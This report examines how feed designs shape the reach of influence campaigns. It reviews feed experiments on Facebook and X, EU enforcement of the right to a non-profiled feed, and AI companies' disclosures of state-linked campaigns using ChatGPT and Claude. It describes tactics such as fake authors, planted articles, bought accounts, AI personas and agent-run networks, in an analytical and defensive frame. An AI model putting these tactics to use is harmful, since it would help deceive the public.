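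None of the main comparisons includes the defenses that had the most effect in the arithmetic about reports. Saeed and colleagues left out moderators, and neither SimSoM nor CoSimRec has readers who flag posts. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) did simulate removal, using real delays in removing illegal content to set the speed of moderation. It found that longer delays gave such content more reach and exposure, though not in proportion to the delay.

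*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) measured how people use a ranked news list in an experiment, used those measurements in a simulation, and then tested two versions of the ranking on people. The simulation varied personalization and the reward for engagement separately. The test on people compared a version with neither to a version with a lot of both, so it can't separate their effects.

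Adding a campaign to this method would come closest to testing the claim for shared feeds. IO Factory already has the necessary features, since its users can change the feed and discovery rules while keeping the same campaign and civilians. Olejnik and colleagues have not yet reported such runs.

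## What happens when real users are given a different feed?

Several research teams have changed real users' feeds, but none tracked a known influence campaign through them. Most compared a platform's personalized ranking with a chronological feed, and none gave users a shared feed.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known of these experiments, run with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, a random group of consenting American users got a chronological feed, while a control group kept Meta's usual ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

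People with the chronological feed used the platforms less but saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than people with the algorithmic feed. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was about 69% higher in the chronological feed. Less time on the site offsets some of that increase, but if the chronological group read a fifth fewer posts, for example, they would still have seen about a third more untrustworthy ones. The researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

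Posting frequency may explain the increase, though the experiment didn't test this. If a user follows 50 accounts that post once a day and one that posts 50 times a day, the frequent poster fills half of a chronological feed. A ranking algorithm can limit this, as X's does by lowering the score of each additional post from the same author. Language models make frequent posting easy, so a campaign account that already has followers would benefit from a chronological feed.

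The size of the result is in doubt because Meta changed its algorithm during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible, and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24%.

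If the emergency changes had lowered the share of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would still have shown about 22% less of it than the chronological feed. This figure is rough because the changes covered only part of the experiment, the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a wave of false claims about the election may have hidden some of the effect. The ordinary ranking would probably still have shown less untrustworthy content, but that depended on Facebook choosing to demote such sources. According to some Facebook employees, the company later withdrew the emergency changes to protect its growth.

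A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds instead of changing the order of posts. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* reports that people then saw far less political news and less news from untrustworthy sources, but more uncivil content. Since campaigns rely on reposts to enter following-only timelines, this experiment is more relevant to how they spread than the change to chronological order is.

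### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran their experiment without X's cooperation. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023 and paid them to stay on either the For You feed or the chronological Following feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using For You and 24% the chronological feed. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed all or most of the time.

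Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to For You used X more and shifted toward conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of views about policy and current news. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view President Zelenskyy positively. Among people who started on For You, switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on any of these views.

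The accounts people followed help explain the difference. Of those who moved to For You, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers had this information for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, so the gap amounts to about ten people. But after seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds also contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed.

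Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, that people who had chosen a chronological feed differ from those who accepted the default. If their main explanation is right, though, a following-only timeline offers less protection than it seems to. Once a recommender has led someone to follow a campaign's persona, the persona's posts keep appearing after that person switches to chronological order.

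A browser extension also saved the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. The table describes those posts.

| | Chronological feed | For You |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
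| Likes on the median post | 40 | 933 |

A campaign persona posing as a partisan activist would be the type of account the algorithm favored. But three quarters of the posts in For You had at least 174 likes, which suggests that new accounts with no audience rarely appeared there. Some posts may have had that many likes only because the algorithm had already shown them widely. X has also changed both feeds since 2023, and its boost for small accounts may now let more new accounts in.

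### Which timeline carries better sources?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, studied news on X by following 243 users for three weeks in late 2023. In the first week they only recorded what people saw. In the second they randomly restricted each person to either the algorithmic or the chronological timeline, and in the third they switched each person to the other one. The algorithmic timeline contained less news, but that news was less extreme and slightly more reliable.

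Gauthier and colleagues also found that For You showed less news and tilted toward conservative posts. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues judged only the news, and most of what people see on X is not news, so a feed can carry a few good news articles among many posts from activists.

Other work compares how the two timelines distribute attention. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared real Twitter users' algorithmic feeds with the chronological feeds they would have seen at the same moment. A smaller number of accounts dominated the algorithmic feeds, and much of the difference came from Elon Musk's own posts. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) likewise estimated that chronological order would spread users' engagement more evenly among the accounts they follow. A feed that concentrates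 attention gives less reach to a campaign that relies on many small fake accounts and more to one that gets a very popular account to repeat its story, as Storm-1516 tries to do.

Audits of this kind compare algorithmic and chronological timelines, both made up of posts that people wrote for the algorithm. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, another comparison of Twitter timelines, notes that if users learn to write what the algorithm rewards, their posts also appear in the chronological timeline. An audit at a single point in time would miss this change in what people write and could underestimate the algorithm's influence.

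### Reordering a feed from outside

Researchers can also reorder a feed themselves. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025, describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, then moved them up or down the user's feed.

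People who saw fewer of these posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more. The change did not last beyond the experiment. How often people opened X each day did not change measurably, so a platform might be able to demote this kind of post without losing users. But the method works only on posts that a model can recognize. If an AI persona chatted about cows for months before mentioning the dairy law, the model would have little to detect.

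Demotion can greatly reduce exposure to sources a platform has already identified. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) used Meta's data to study sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. Average users saw little content from these sources, and a small group saw most of it. In an experiment lasting several months, the researchers cut exposure to these sources in users' feeds by about 70% on both platforms, with no measurable effect on the attitudes they tested.

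A 70% cut is much larger than the change between algorithmic and chronological order in 2020. This suggests that a platform's knowledge of its sources matters more than which of these orders it uses. But a new campaign account has no record of misinformation, so a list of known offenders would not catch it.

### A chronological feed is not a shared feed

The experiments weaken the popular argument that removing personalization is enough to protect users. On Facebook, a chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy content, and on X, news in the chronological timeline was slightly less reliable. But each user still gets a separate list in a chronological feed, so the results provide little evidence about Hacker News or other sites where everyone sees the same ranking.

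The X experiments also changed inventory and ranking at once, so if one feed had let in more fakes, nobody could tell from the comparison which change was responsible. Ex, van Eeden and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scrolling towards the ballot box*, a report for the Dutch parliament, that "amplification" always means amplification relative to some alternative feed. In the X experiments, that alternative was never a shared feed.

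The measures of quality also don't detect coordination. Guess and colleagues treated a source as untrustworthy if it had two or more reports against it, while Bagchi and colleagues relied on ratings of news sites. A new AI persona that writes a false claim in its own words, without a link, would pass both tests. A feed could therefore score better on these measures while showing more of a campaign's posts.

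### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give different groups of users a shared ranking and a personalized ranking of the same pool of posts. It would also need a chronological feed and a ranked feed that both draw only on followed accounts, to separate the effect of which posts are available from the effect of how they are ranked.

Researchers can't create a realistic shared list by assigning individuals at random, because readers' votes produce the list. If 1% of X's users got a voted front page and only they could vote, that 1% would decide what was on it, and fake accounts could easily outvote them. If everyone voted, the other 99% would be voting on posts they had found through their personalized feeds. The researchers would have to assign whole communities to each feed, or run separate copies of a site as Salganik, Dodds and Watts did with songs.

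They would also need to know which posts belonged to a campaign. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension that recorded 268,532 posts from each feed. With a list of accounts that X later removed for coordinated behavior, researchers could count those accounts' posts in each feed. The count would miss campaigns that X never caught, and it would mislead if X caught campaigns more easily in one feed than the other. Planting harmless invented stories would avoid this problem but would test only the tactics that the researchers thought of.

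A sample of a few thousand people is probably too small. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* linked a survey to respondents' timelines and found that 1% of users accounted for most exposure to the Russian campaign in 2016. In a sample the size of Gauthier and colleagues', that 1% would be about 50 people, so a few heavy users landing in one group could decide the result.

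Platforms have large enough samples to test how feeds affect the reach of influence campaigns. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used an experiment in which Twitter kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed as a control group. It found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Twitter could have used the same groups to compare views of accounts it later banned, which would at least have tested personalized feeds against chronological ones.

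Outsiders need the companies' cooperation for this. Ex and colleagues write that independent researchers struggle to learn which content is spreading and whom it reaches. Access may improve somewhat on X, since Chapman (2026), in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, reports that in July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to give researchers the data access that EU law requires.

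### Europe's right to a feed without profiling

The Digital Services Act also lets users in the European Union leave the personalized feed. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the use of a person's data or behavior to personalize what they see. Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users switch options at any time through a control that is easy to reach from the feed, and Article 25 forbids designs that manipulate users' choices.

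The law does not require a chronological feed or a shared one, and platforms have offered different options since 2023. On Instagram and Facebook, users can see posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. TikTok's option shows videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world, according to Verdict's *TikTok announces new features to appease EU Digital Services Act*. People in the same area presumably see many of the same videos, so this option is close to a shared ranking.

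A campaign would therefore face different obstacles under the same law. It would need followers or reposts on Instagram's option, while on TikTok's it would need a widely popular video, which would then appear to everyone in the area who had switched. Researchers could use TikTok's two feeds as a rough version of the missing comparison, although the people who switch may not be typical users.

#### Few figures on use

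No platform appears to have published how many people use these options, and the European Commission doesn't seem to know either. In August 2025 it sought outside experts to study, among other things, how often users switch (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The 24% of American X users who were on the chronological feed in 2023 may be a high estimate for other platforms, because X put that feed in a tab beside For You.

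Far fewer people use other optional settings. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* found in internal company documents that fewer than 2% of minors used many of the platforms' safety tools, such as reminders to take a break. If only 2% of users switch away from the recommended feed and they are otherwise typical, a campaign that gets a million views through recommendations loses about 20,000 of those views.

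Platforms also make switching unattractive. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with the Belgian regulator in March, alleges that YouTube users can get the non-profiled option only by turning off their watch history and losing the record of what they have watched. The screens for creating an account don't mention the option.

#### Enforcement so far

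In the main court case, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands in September 2025. It sued because Instagram and Facebook hid the option of a non-profiled feed and returned users to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. On October 2 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to save users' choices.

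The judges had hurried because of the Dutch election on October 29, but another ruling suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on January 6, 2026, though about 4% of users did not get them until mid-March. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order that month and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, at €100,000 a day. Meta dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law but said it would contest that finding in separate proceedings. According to Fabbri, Bits of Freedom announced in May that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, so the outcome is still open.

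The case also shows how weak routine checks can be. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the yearly audits that the Act requires, reports that Meta's auditors at EY found the control on Facebook to be "directly and easily accessible". At YouTube, EY's auditors went further and compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings.

Enforcement has moved more slowly outside the Netherlands. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened two investigations into Facebook and Instagram on May 5, 2026 (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). It is examining whether users can easily choose a feed that isn't based on profiling and whether Meta's design steers them away from it. Meta denies breaking the law (Irish Examiner, *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over 'dark patterns'*).

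The Commission has mostly used other parts of the Act. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for deceptive design, and AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 over illegal products. In February 2026 it opened a case against the clothing retailer Shein, partly over the transparency of its recommender systems. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission's November finding on TikTok's For You feed rests on the risk-assessment duties in Articles 34 and 35. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, complains that the Commission has left Article 38 unused. Fabbri suggests that the Commission may prefer to wait and see how platforms redesign their feeds, because platforms could easily challenge any official view of what a compliant feed looks like.

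## How far have real AI-assisted campaigns travelled?

None of the experiments on real users followed a known campaign through a feed. The best evidence of how far campaigns travel comes from the companies that catch them and publish what they found. Social media platforms have done this for years, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2024. Unlike a platform, an AI developer can read what an operator typed into its model. It can then search the web for posts with the same wording and look up how many people viewed them, but it usually knows much less about what happened next.

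### The Breakout Scale

Investigators use the Breakout Scale to compare campaigns. Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, proposed the scale in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution.

| Category | How far the campaign has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without leaving the campaign's own circle |
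| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | News media outside social networks carry it |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it |
| 6 | It leads to a government response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

The scale measures the kinds of places a message has reached, not how many people saw it. A post with 150,000 views on X can belong to a Category 3 campaign, while an article on a small regional news site can put a campaign in Category 4 even if only 200 people read it.

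### Fourteen campaigns from 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic rated at least 14 influence campaigns in 2026. OpenAI covered six of them in four reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026). The other eight come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). OpenAI's October report described a Russian campaign that it calls "Dark Clark", which was the first Category 5 campaign OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

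| Campaign | Where it ran | Output | Known reach | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dark Clark", Russian, aimed at Latin America | Fake research center, news outlets | Research, forged leaks | News outlets repeated its stories, according to the operators | 5 | Bot Mutiny |
| "Trolling Stone", about an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Medium, news sites | Articles and comments | Pages with a few hundred followers; regional news sites ran some articles | 4, low end | OpenAI |
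| "No Bell", Russian, aimed at Africa | Facebook, news sites | Posts and commentary | Largest page had about 3,000 followers; news sites ran the commentary | 4, low end | OpenAI |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio, Telegram, news sites | Daily scripts and posts | Daily FM broadcasts | 4 | Anthropic |
| "Fish Food", Russian | X, Telegram | Batches of short posts | From 57 to over 150,000 views in one batch | 3, top end | OpenAI |
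| International Burke Institute, Russian-run | Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook, LinkedIn | Promotional posts and replies | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | 3, low end | OpenAI |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Iranian apps, X and others | Manuals, plans, posts | Channels close to the Revolutionary Guards shared it | 3 | Anthropic |
| Fake news for Bangladesh's Awami League | Facebook, YouTube, TikTok | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Several channels, no sign of a wider audience | 3 | Anthropic |
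| UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Several social platforms | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Unconfirmed | 3 | Anthropic |
| LKM, a French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites, X | At least 8,913 articles | Little visible response | 2 | Anthropic |
| Election platform for Malaysia | X, fake news site | About 1,000 fake accounts | Millions of likes and views by its own count | 2 | Anthropic |
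| Network tied to the Iranian exile group MEK | Telegram, Instagram, X, broadcasting | Impersonation, AI spokespeople | Its own outlets and accounts | 2 | Anthropic |
| "Tech and Tariffs", Chinese | X | Comments and cartoons | Little or none | 1 | OpenAI |
| Political posts in Kenya | X | Batches of 50 posts | None beyond its own circle | 1 | Anthropic |

All four campaigns rated 4 or 5 got material into news outlets or onto the radio. This is partly by definition, because a campaign normally enters Category 4 when the news media carry it. The ratings also depend on judgment, so a gap of one category means little. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos turned up on several channels and platforms, though it found no sign that they had reached anyone outside the operation. It put LKM in Category 2 for articles that also stayed within the operation's own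 sites and accounts.

The companies' comparisons of actual audiences are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. OpenAI found that, among the campaigns in its October report, those aimed at established news outlets seemed to have reached more people than those relying on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Anthropic found that most of the content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement. The widest genuine reach came when state media distributed the content through FM, satellite and shortwave radio and global television.

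### More text did not mean more readers

LKM could produce text easily with AI, but its audience was not among the largest in the table. The agency registered its domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and gave the sites matching X accounts. It then had Claude write articles and rewrite real news in about 20 languages, sometimes slanting one story in opposite directions for different readers. More than 250 other X accounts commented on the articles and shared them. "No Bell" got further with a single invented author, Dr. Manuel Godsin. OpenAI found his name on 53 articles, which were published by African news sites that had their own readers. Anthropic says it stopped LKM early, so the agency might have gained readers later, perhaps through search engines, for which it had optimized the articles.

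A Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, did even worse. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but the same user later asked it to polish a report showing that the campaign had gone ahead. Of the few cartoons and videos OpenAI found, no YouTube video had more than four views, and the most-viewed cartoon on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108. The operators recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts in the first few days.

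OpenAI's June report describes two Chinese campaigns but assigns a category only to "Tech and Tariffs". The other, "Data Center Bandwagon", posted comments and pictures on X blaming AI data centers for rising electricity bills, alongside links to real news stories. Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They had studied Facebook's groups, hashtags, advertising tools and recommendation system in detail, and planned to build believable personas and test topics repeatedly. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond its own activity. The plan shows that operators think about feeds much as ordinary marketers do, but the posts OpenAI found were on X, so they don't show how the plan worked on Facebook.

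The number of fake accounts hasn't risen sharply on X either. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* estimates that China and Russia each had 5,000 to 11,000 inauthentic accounts active there throughout a three-year period. Operators reused old accounts for new campaigns. The company suggests that the operators may lack the skill to create accounts with AI agents, or that X may block such attempts well enough.

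Ratings of AI-assisted campaigns have risen. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that OpenAI described five operations in May 2024, none above Category 2. Two and a half years later, an operation called "Dark Clark" reached Category 5. This doesn't show that AI carried campaigns further, because "Dark Clark" used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see its operators generating campaign content.

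"Dark Clark", the highest-rated campaign in the table, was also one of the least automated. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the campaign's operators ran a fake organization called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. The center recruited local people, who apparently did their research in good faith and did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published seems to have been their original work, though the operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.

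### Six posts from one prompt

The "Fish Food" campaign comes close to an experiment on what gives a post reach, because accounts of very different sizes posted text from the same batch. It belonged to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. An operator once asked ChatGPT for a batch of short posts and got seven, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most-viewed post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827.

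The same model wrote both posts from the same prompt, so the quality of the AI text can't easily explain a gap of more than 2,600 to one. OpenAI concluded that the accounts' follower counts were the more likely cause.

But follower counts don't fully explain the gap in views. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers but more than 2,600 times as many views. It got roughly one view for every four followers, while the smaller account got one for every 14 or 15. Large accounts may get extra views from reposts or X's recommender, and many of the small account's followers may have been inactive or fake.

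The comparison also lacks random assignment, so the operators could have given the best post to the biggest account. The posts differed in wording and perhaps in timing. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the texts reached these accounts, some of which also posted material that ChatGPT had not written. Randomly assigning many batches of posts to accounts would show the effect of account size, and X could get a close estimate by comparing similar posts from accounts of different sizes.

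Still, followers seem to have mattered more than recommendations here. If X had tested all six posts on similar people and promoted the ones they liked, it is very unlikely that one would have received only 57 views. The code that X published in August 2026 boosts small accounts, but that boost may not have existed when these posts appeared.

Much of this advantage would disappear on a shared list. Hacker News has no followers, so a submission from a famous user starts with the same single vote as anyone else's. An operator could still use a large X account to send voters to the site, though the ring detector might flag a crowd that arrives together. An account with 600,000 followers would be an even greater advantage on a following-only timeline.

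Operators therefore have good reason to buy or reuse accounts that already have followers. Kenya Watchtower, one of the Facebook pages in "No Bell", was originally called "Farmtown5", and OpenAI thinks the campaign got it from an unrelated supplier. Text makes up little of the cost in Rybar's own plans. The "Fish Food" operator asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for clients, including paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Other proposals covered campaigns on the ground in Africa, the most ambitious with a budget of up to $600,000 a year.

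### Where a recommender may have helped

On TikTok, a video can get many more views than the account has followers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI first described in 2024. Its TikTok channel, which featured an AI-generated newsreader, had about 1,900 followers and 56 videos. Views per video ranged from 87 to 63,300, and the highest figure is about 33 views for every follower. On YouTube, where the operation had a similar number of subscribers, 50 videos averaged about 5,100 views each.

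Most of these viewers can't have been followers. A recommender probably brought them in, as the description of TikTok's feed would predict. The spread from 87 to 63,300 views within one channel fits an operator making many attempts and occasionally getting lucky. But the operator may also have bought views. The software behind the Malaysian campaign had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had reshared the "Stop News" videos or that news media had cited them. The campaign's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

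A larger case appeared on TikTok before the US midterm elections. Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026) summarizes reporting by *The New York Times*, which found at least 304 accounts since January with realistic AI-generated men and women promoting Donald Trump. Many have since vanished. Trump reposted content from at least one of them, a platinum-blond avatar making false claims about California's governor. A repost by a president would count as Category 5, and it shows that a new persona may need little help from the recommender if one very prominent person notices it. We can't tell from the number of accounts how many people watched the others or whether a single operator ran them.

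AI agents may now be able to build audiences as well as write posts. *The New York Times* reported in September that an Iranian campaign had used agents and open Chinese models to run accounts posing as ordinary Americans in big cities. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026 and had nearly 80,000 followers, according to the summary in *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026). They posted memes and criticism of Republicans, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments.

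The whole Iranian network had less than a seventh of the followers of the one large X account in "Fish Food". But if the followers were real people, the agents gained them with little human labor, and gaining followers was the hardest step for older bot farms. The count may be inflated, because agents can follow each other and operators can buy followers. *The New York Times* also described an experiment in which the Israeli company IntelEye used the Chinese model DeepSeek to control thousands of accounts discussing Israel's election. IntelEye called it a safety test and admitted that it should have told the platforms. Meta said it had removed most of the linked accounts. Operators can clearly create thousands of accounts on at least some platforms, but keeping them seems harder.

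### Articles in real news outlets

News sites gave several campaigns readers they could not have reached through their own accounts. In the Iranian half of OpenAI's October report, "Bogus Bylines", operators used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reported that real outlets published nearly 100 of the articles under invented names. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) puts the number of fake Western journalists at seven.

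These inventions needn't be elaborate. Godsin, the author in "No Bell", supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university library or the national research database, and a photograph presented as his also appeared on the profile of a law student in St. Petersburg. An editor could have found this out with a few searches. The operator also asked ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, which many people take as a sign of AI writing. In one article on a Ghanaian site, somebody removed the dashes and left a garbled sentence.

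The "Trolling Stone" campaign set a target of 20 posts a day for each fake account, but its Facebook pages had a few hundred followers and typical posts drew fewer than ten reactions. It reached Category 4 because a handful of its articles appeared on regional news sites in Argentina, though OpenAI couldn't establish how the sites had received or accepted them.

Once a news site has published a planted article, the campaign can spread the link on any kind of feed. On Facebook or X, the outlet's followers may see it and share it. On Reddit or Hacker News, an unconnected reader could submit it and others could vote for it honestly, so defenses against voting rings wouldn't catch it. None of these reports covers a planted article being submitted to a page ranked by votes, so they don't show how often readers there would look up the author.

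Sites can also penalize known sources, as Hacker News did with the Russian state broadcaster RT in 2013. Operators have got around such penalties by running the same stories on other sites, which the penalties don't cover. Anthropic describes a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into articles. A network of Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated the stories, so that each seemed independently confirmed. The fake news site in the Malaysian campaign republished material from the Chinese agency Xinhua and from Sputnik after removing any mention of the source.

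Some campaigns reach people without a feed. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, had created and funded. Listeners heard the scripts on FM radio. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank set up by a marketing firm working for the Israeli government. The institute published more than 100 reports without bylines in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. Neither a shared ranking nor a chronological feed would stop an AI assistant from repeating a claim from these reports.

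### Borrowing somebody else's audience

A campaign without followers or friendly editors can post where people have already gathered. "Trolling Stone" targeted the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone* over an article about alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev. Its accounts commented about him under the magazine's music posts on Facebook and Instagram. Anyone who opened the comments could see them, whichever feed had led that person to the post. One reply to such a comment read only "eh????", which suggests a limit to the method, since a comment about a cult leader stands out under a picture of a musician.

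The International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community that ChatGPT users in Russia promoted, did something similar on Substack. Its account replied to real users' posts on many subjects and asked them to follow its channel. The institute's website looked impressive at first. It listed famous names such as Francis Fukuyama among its experts and offered a research library and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. The replies apparently won few readers, since the institute's own accounts had few subscribers. Telegram channels linked to the campaign, some of which shared the institute's posts, had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each.

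Schneier on Security's *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025) reproduces findings on a network of more than 50 fake X profiles, which investigators named PRISONBREAK, that urged Iranians to revolt. Some of its activity seems to have been timed to Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025. Genuine engagement was limited overall, but some of its posts in large public communities on X got tens of thousands of views. Like subreddits, these communities have moderators and members who could have objected, but the posts evidently stayed up long enough for many people to see them.

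In "Data Center Bandwagon", operators posing as Chinese immigrants, workers, students and mothers in the United States drafted messages to persuade a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living there, to talk about America's failures. If this had worked, the YouTuber's audience would have seen a real video by a real person, and no feed or moderator would have had a fake post to remove.

### Which campaigns get caught

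The table includes only campaigns that were caught. AI companies often catch campaigns while operators are still writing the material, so reach is likely to be low, and a ban may stop a campaign that would have grown. Social media platforms tend to notice campaigns after they have begun to spread. A collection built mostly from AI companies' reports will therefore contain many small campaigns, and its share of failures is weak evidence of how often campaigns fail in general.

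The companies also see only how their own models are used. The Chinese user who reported on the Takaichi campaign described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on local machines. OpenAI learned of this because somebody used ChatGPT to edit the paperwork. Operators who never use a commercial American model would not appear in either company's records, and they may be the more careful ones.

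OpenAI and Anthropic gain from appearing to catch misuse early. OpenAI also had a stake in the subject of its June report, because the campaigns attacked data centers, which the company depends on, and falsely claimed that ChatGPT had leaked its users' data. But OpenAI gave that network the lowest possible rating and published the small numbers, so it did not exaggerate the threat.

Operators, by contrast, are tempted to exaggerate their reach because they report to bosses or sell to clients. The claim that "Dark Clark" got its stories into the news came first from the operators' own reports. The Malaysian campaign's operators recorded millions of likes and views on a dashboard they had built, and Anthropic could not verify any of them. View counts on the platforms are better evidence, although bots inflate those too.

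The biggest gap for comparing feeds is that few of these cases involve sites with a shared ranking. Most of the activity was on X, Facebook, Telegram, YouTube and TikTok. Campaigns may avoid Reddit and Hacker News, they may fail there too quickly for anyone to notice, or investigators may look mainly at the platforms where they expect to find something. OpenAI and Reddit should be able to work together to search Reddit's public comments for text that ChatGPT wrote. Even a list of failed attempts would help, because the reports describe many failures on personalized feeds and almost none on sites with a shared ranking.

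### Reach and persuasion

Even a campaign with a large audience may change few minds. Eady and colleagues (2023) detected no effect of the 2016 Russian Twitter campaign on opinions or turnout, though they could not rule out small effects or effects on particular groups. The people who saw the most Russian posts were mainly strong Republicans, and posts from ordinary news outlets and politicians filled far more of their timelines.

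Some campaigns need to reach only a few people. The operator in "No Bell" wrote an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize and told ChatGPT that it was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team. The operator of the UAE campaign wrote testimony that did not mention the UAE for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. In the network tied to the MEK, an AI agent imitated an Iranian activist in live conversations with his contacts, after operators had it study about 8,400 of his Telegram posts. View counts would be a poor way to judge these three campaigns, and changing how a feed ranks posts would hardly affect them.

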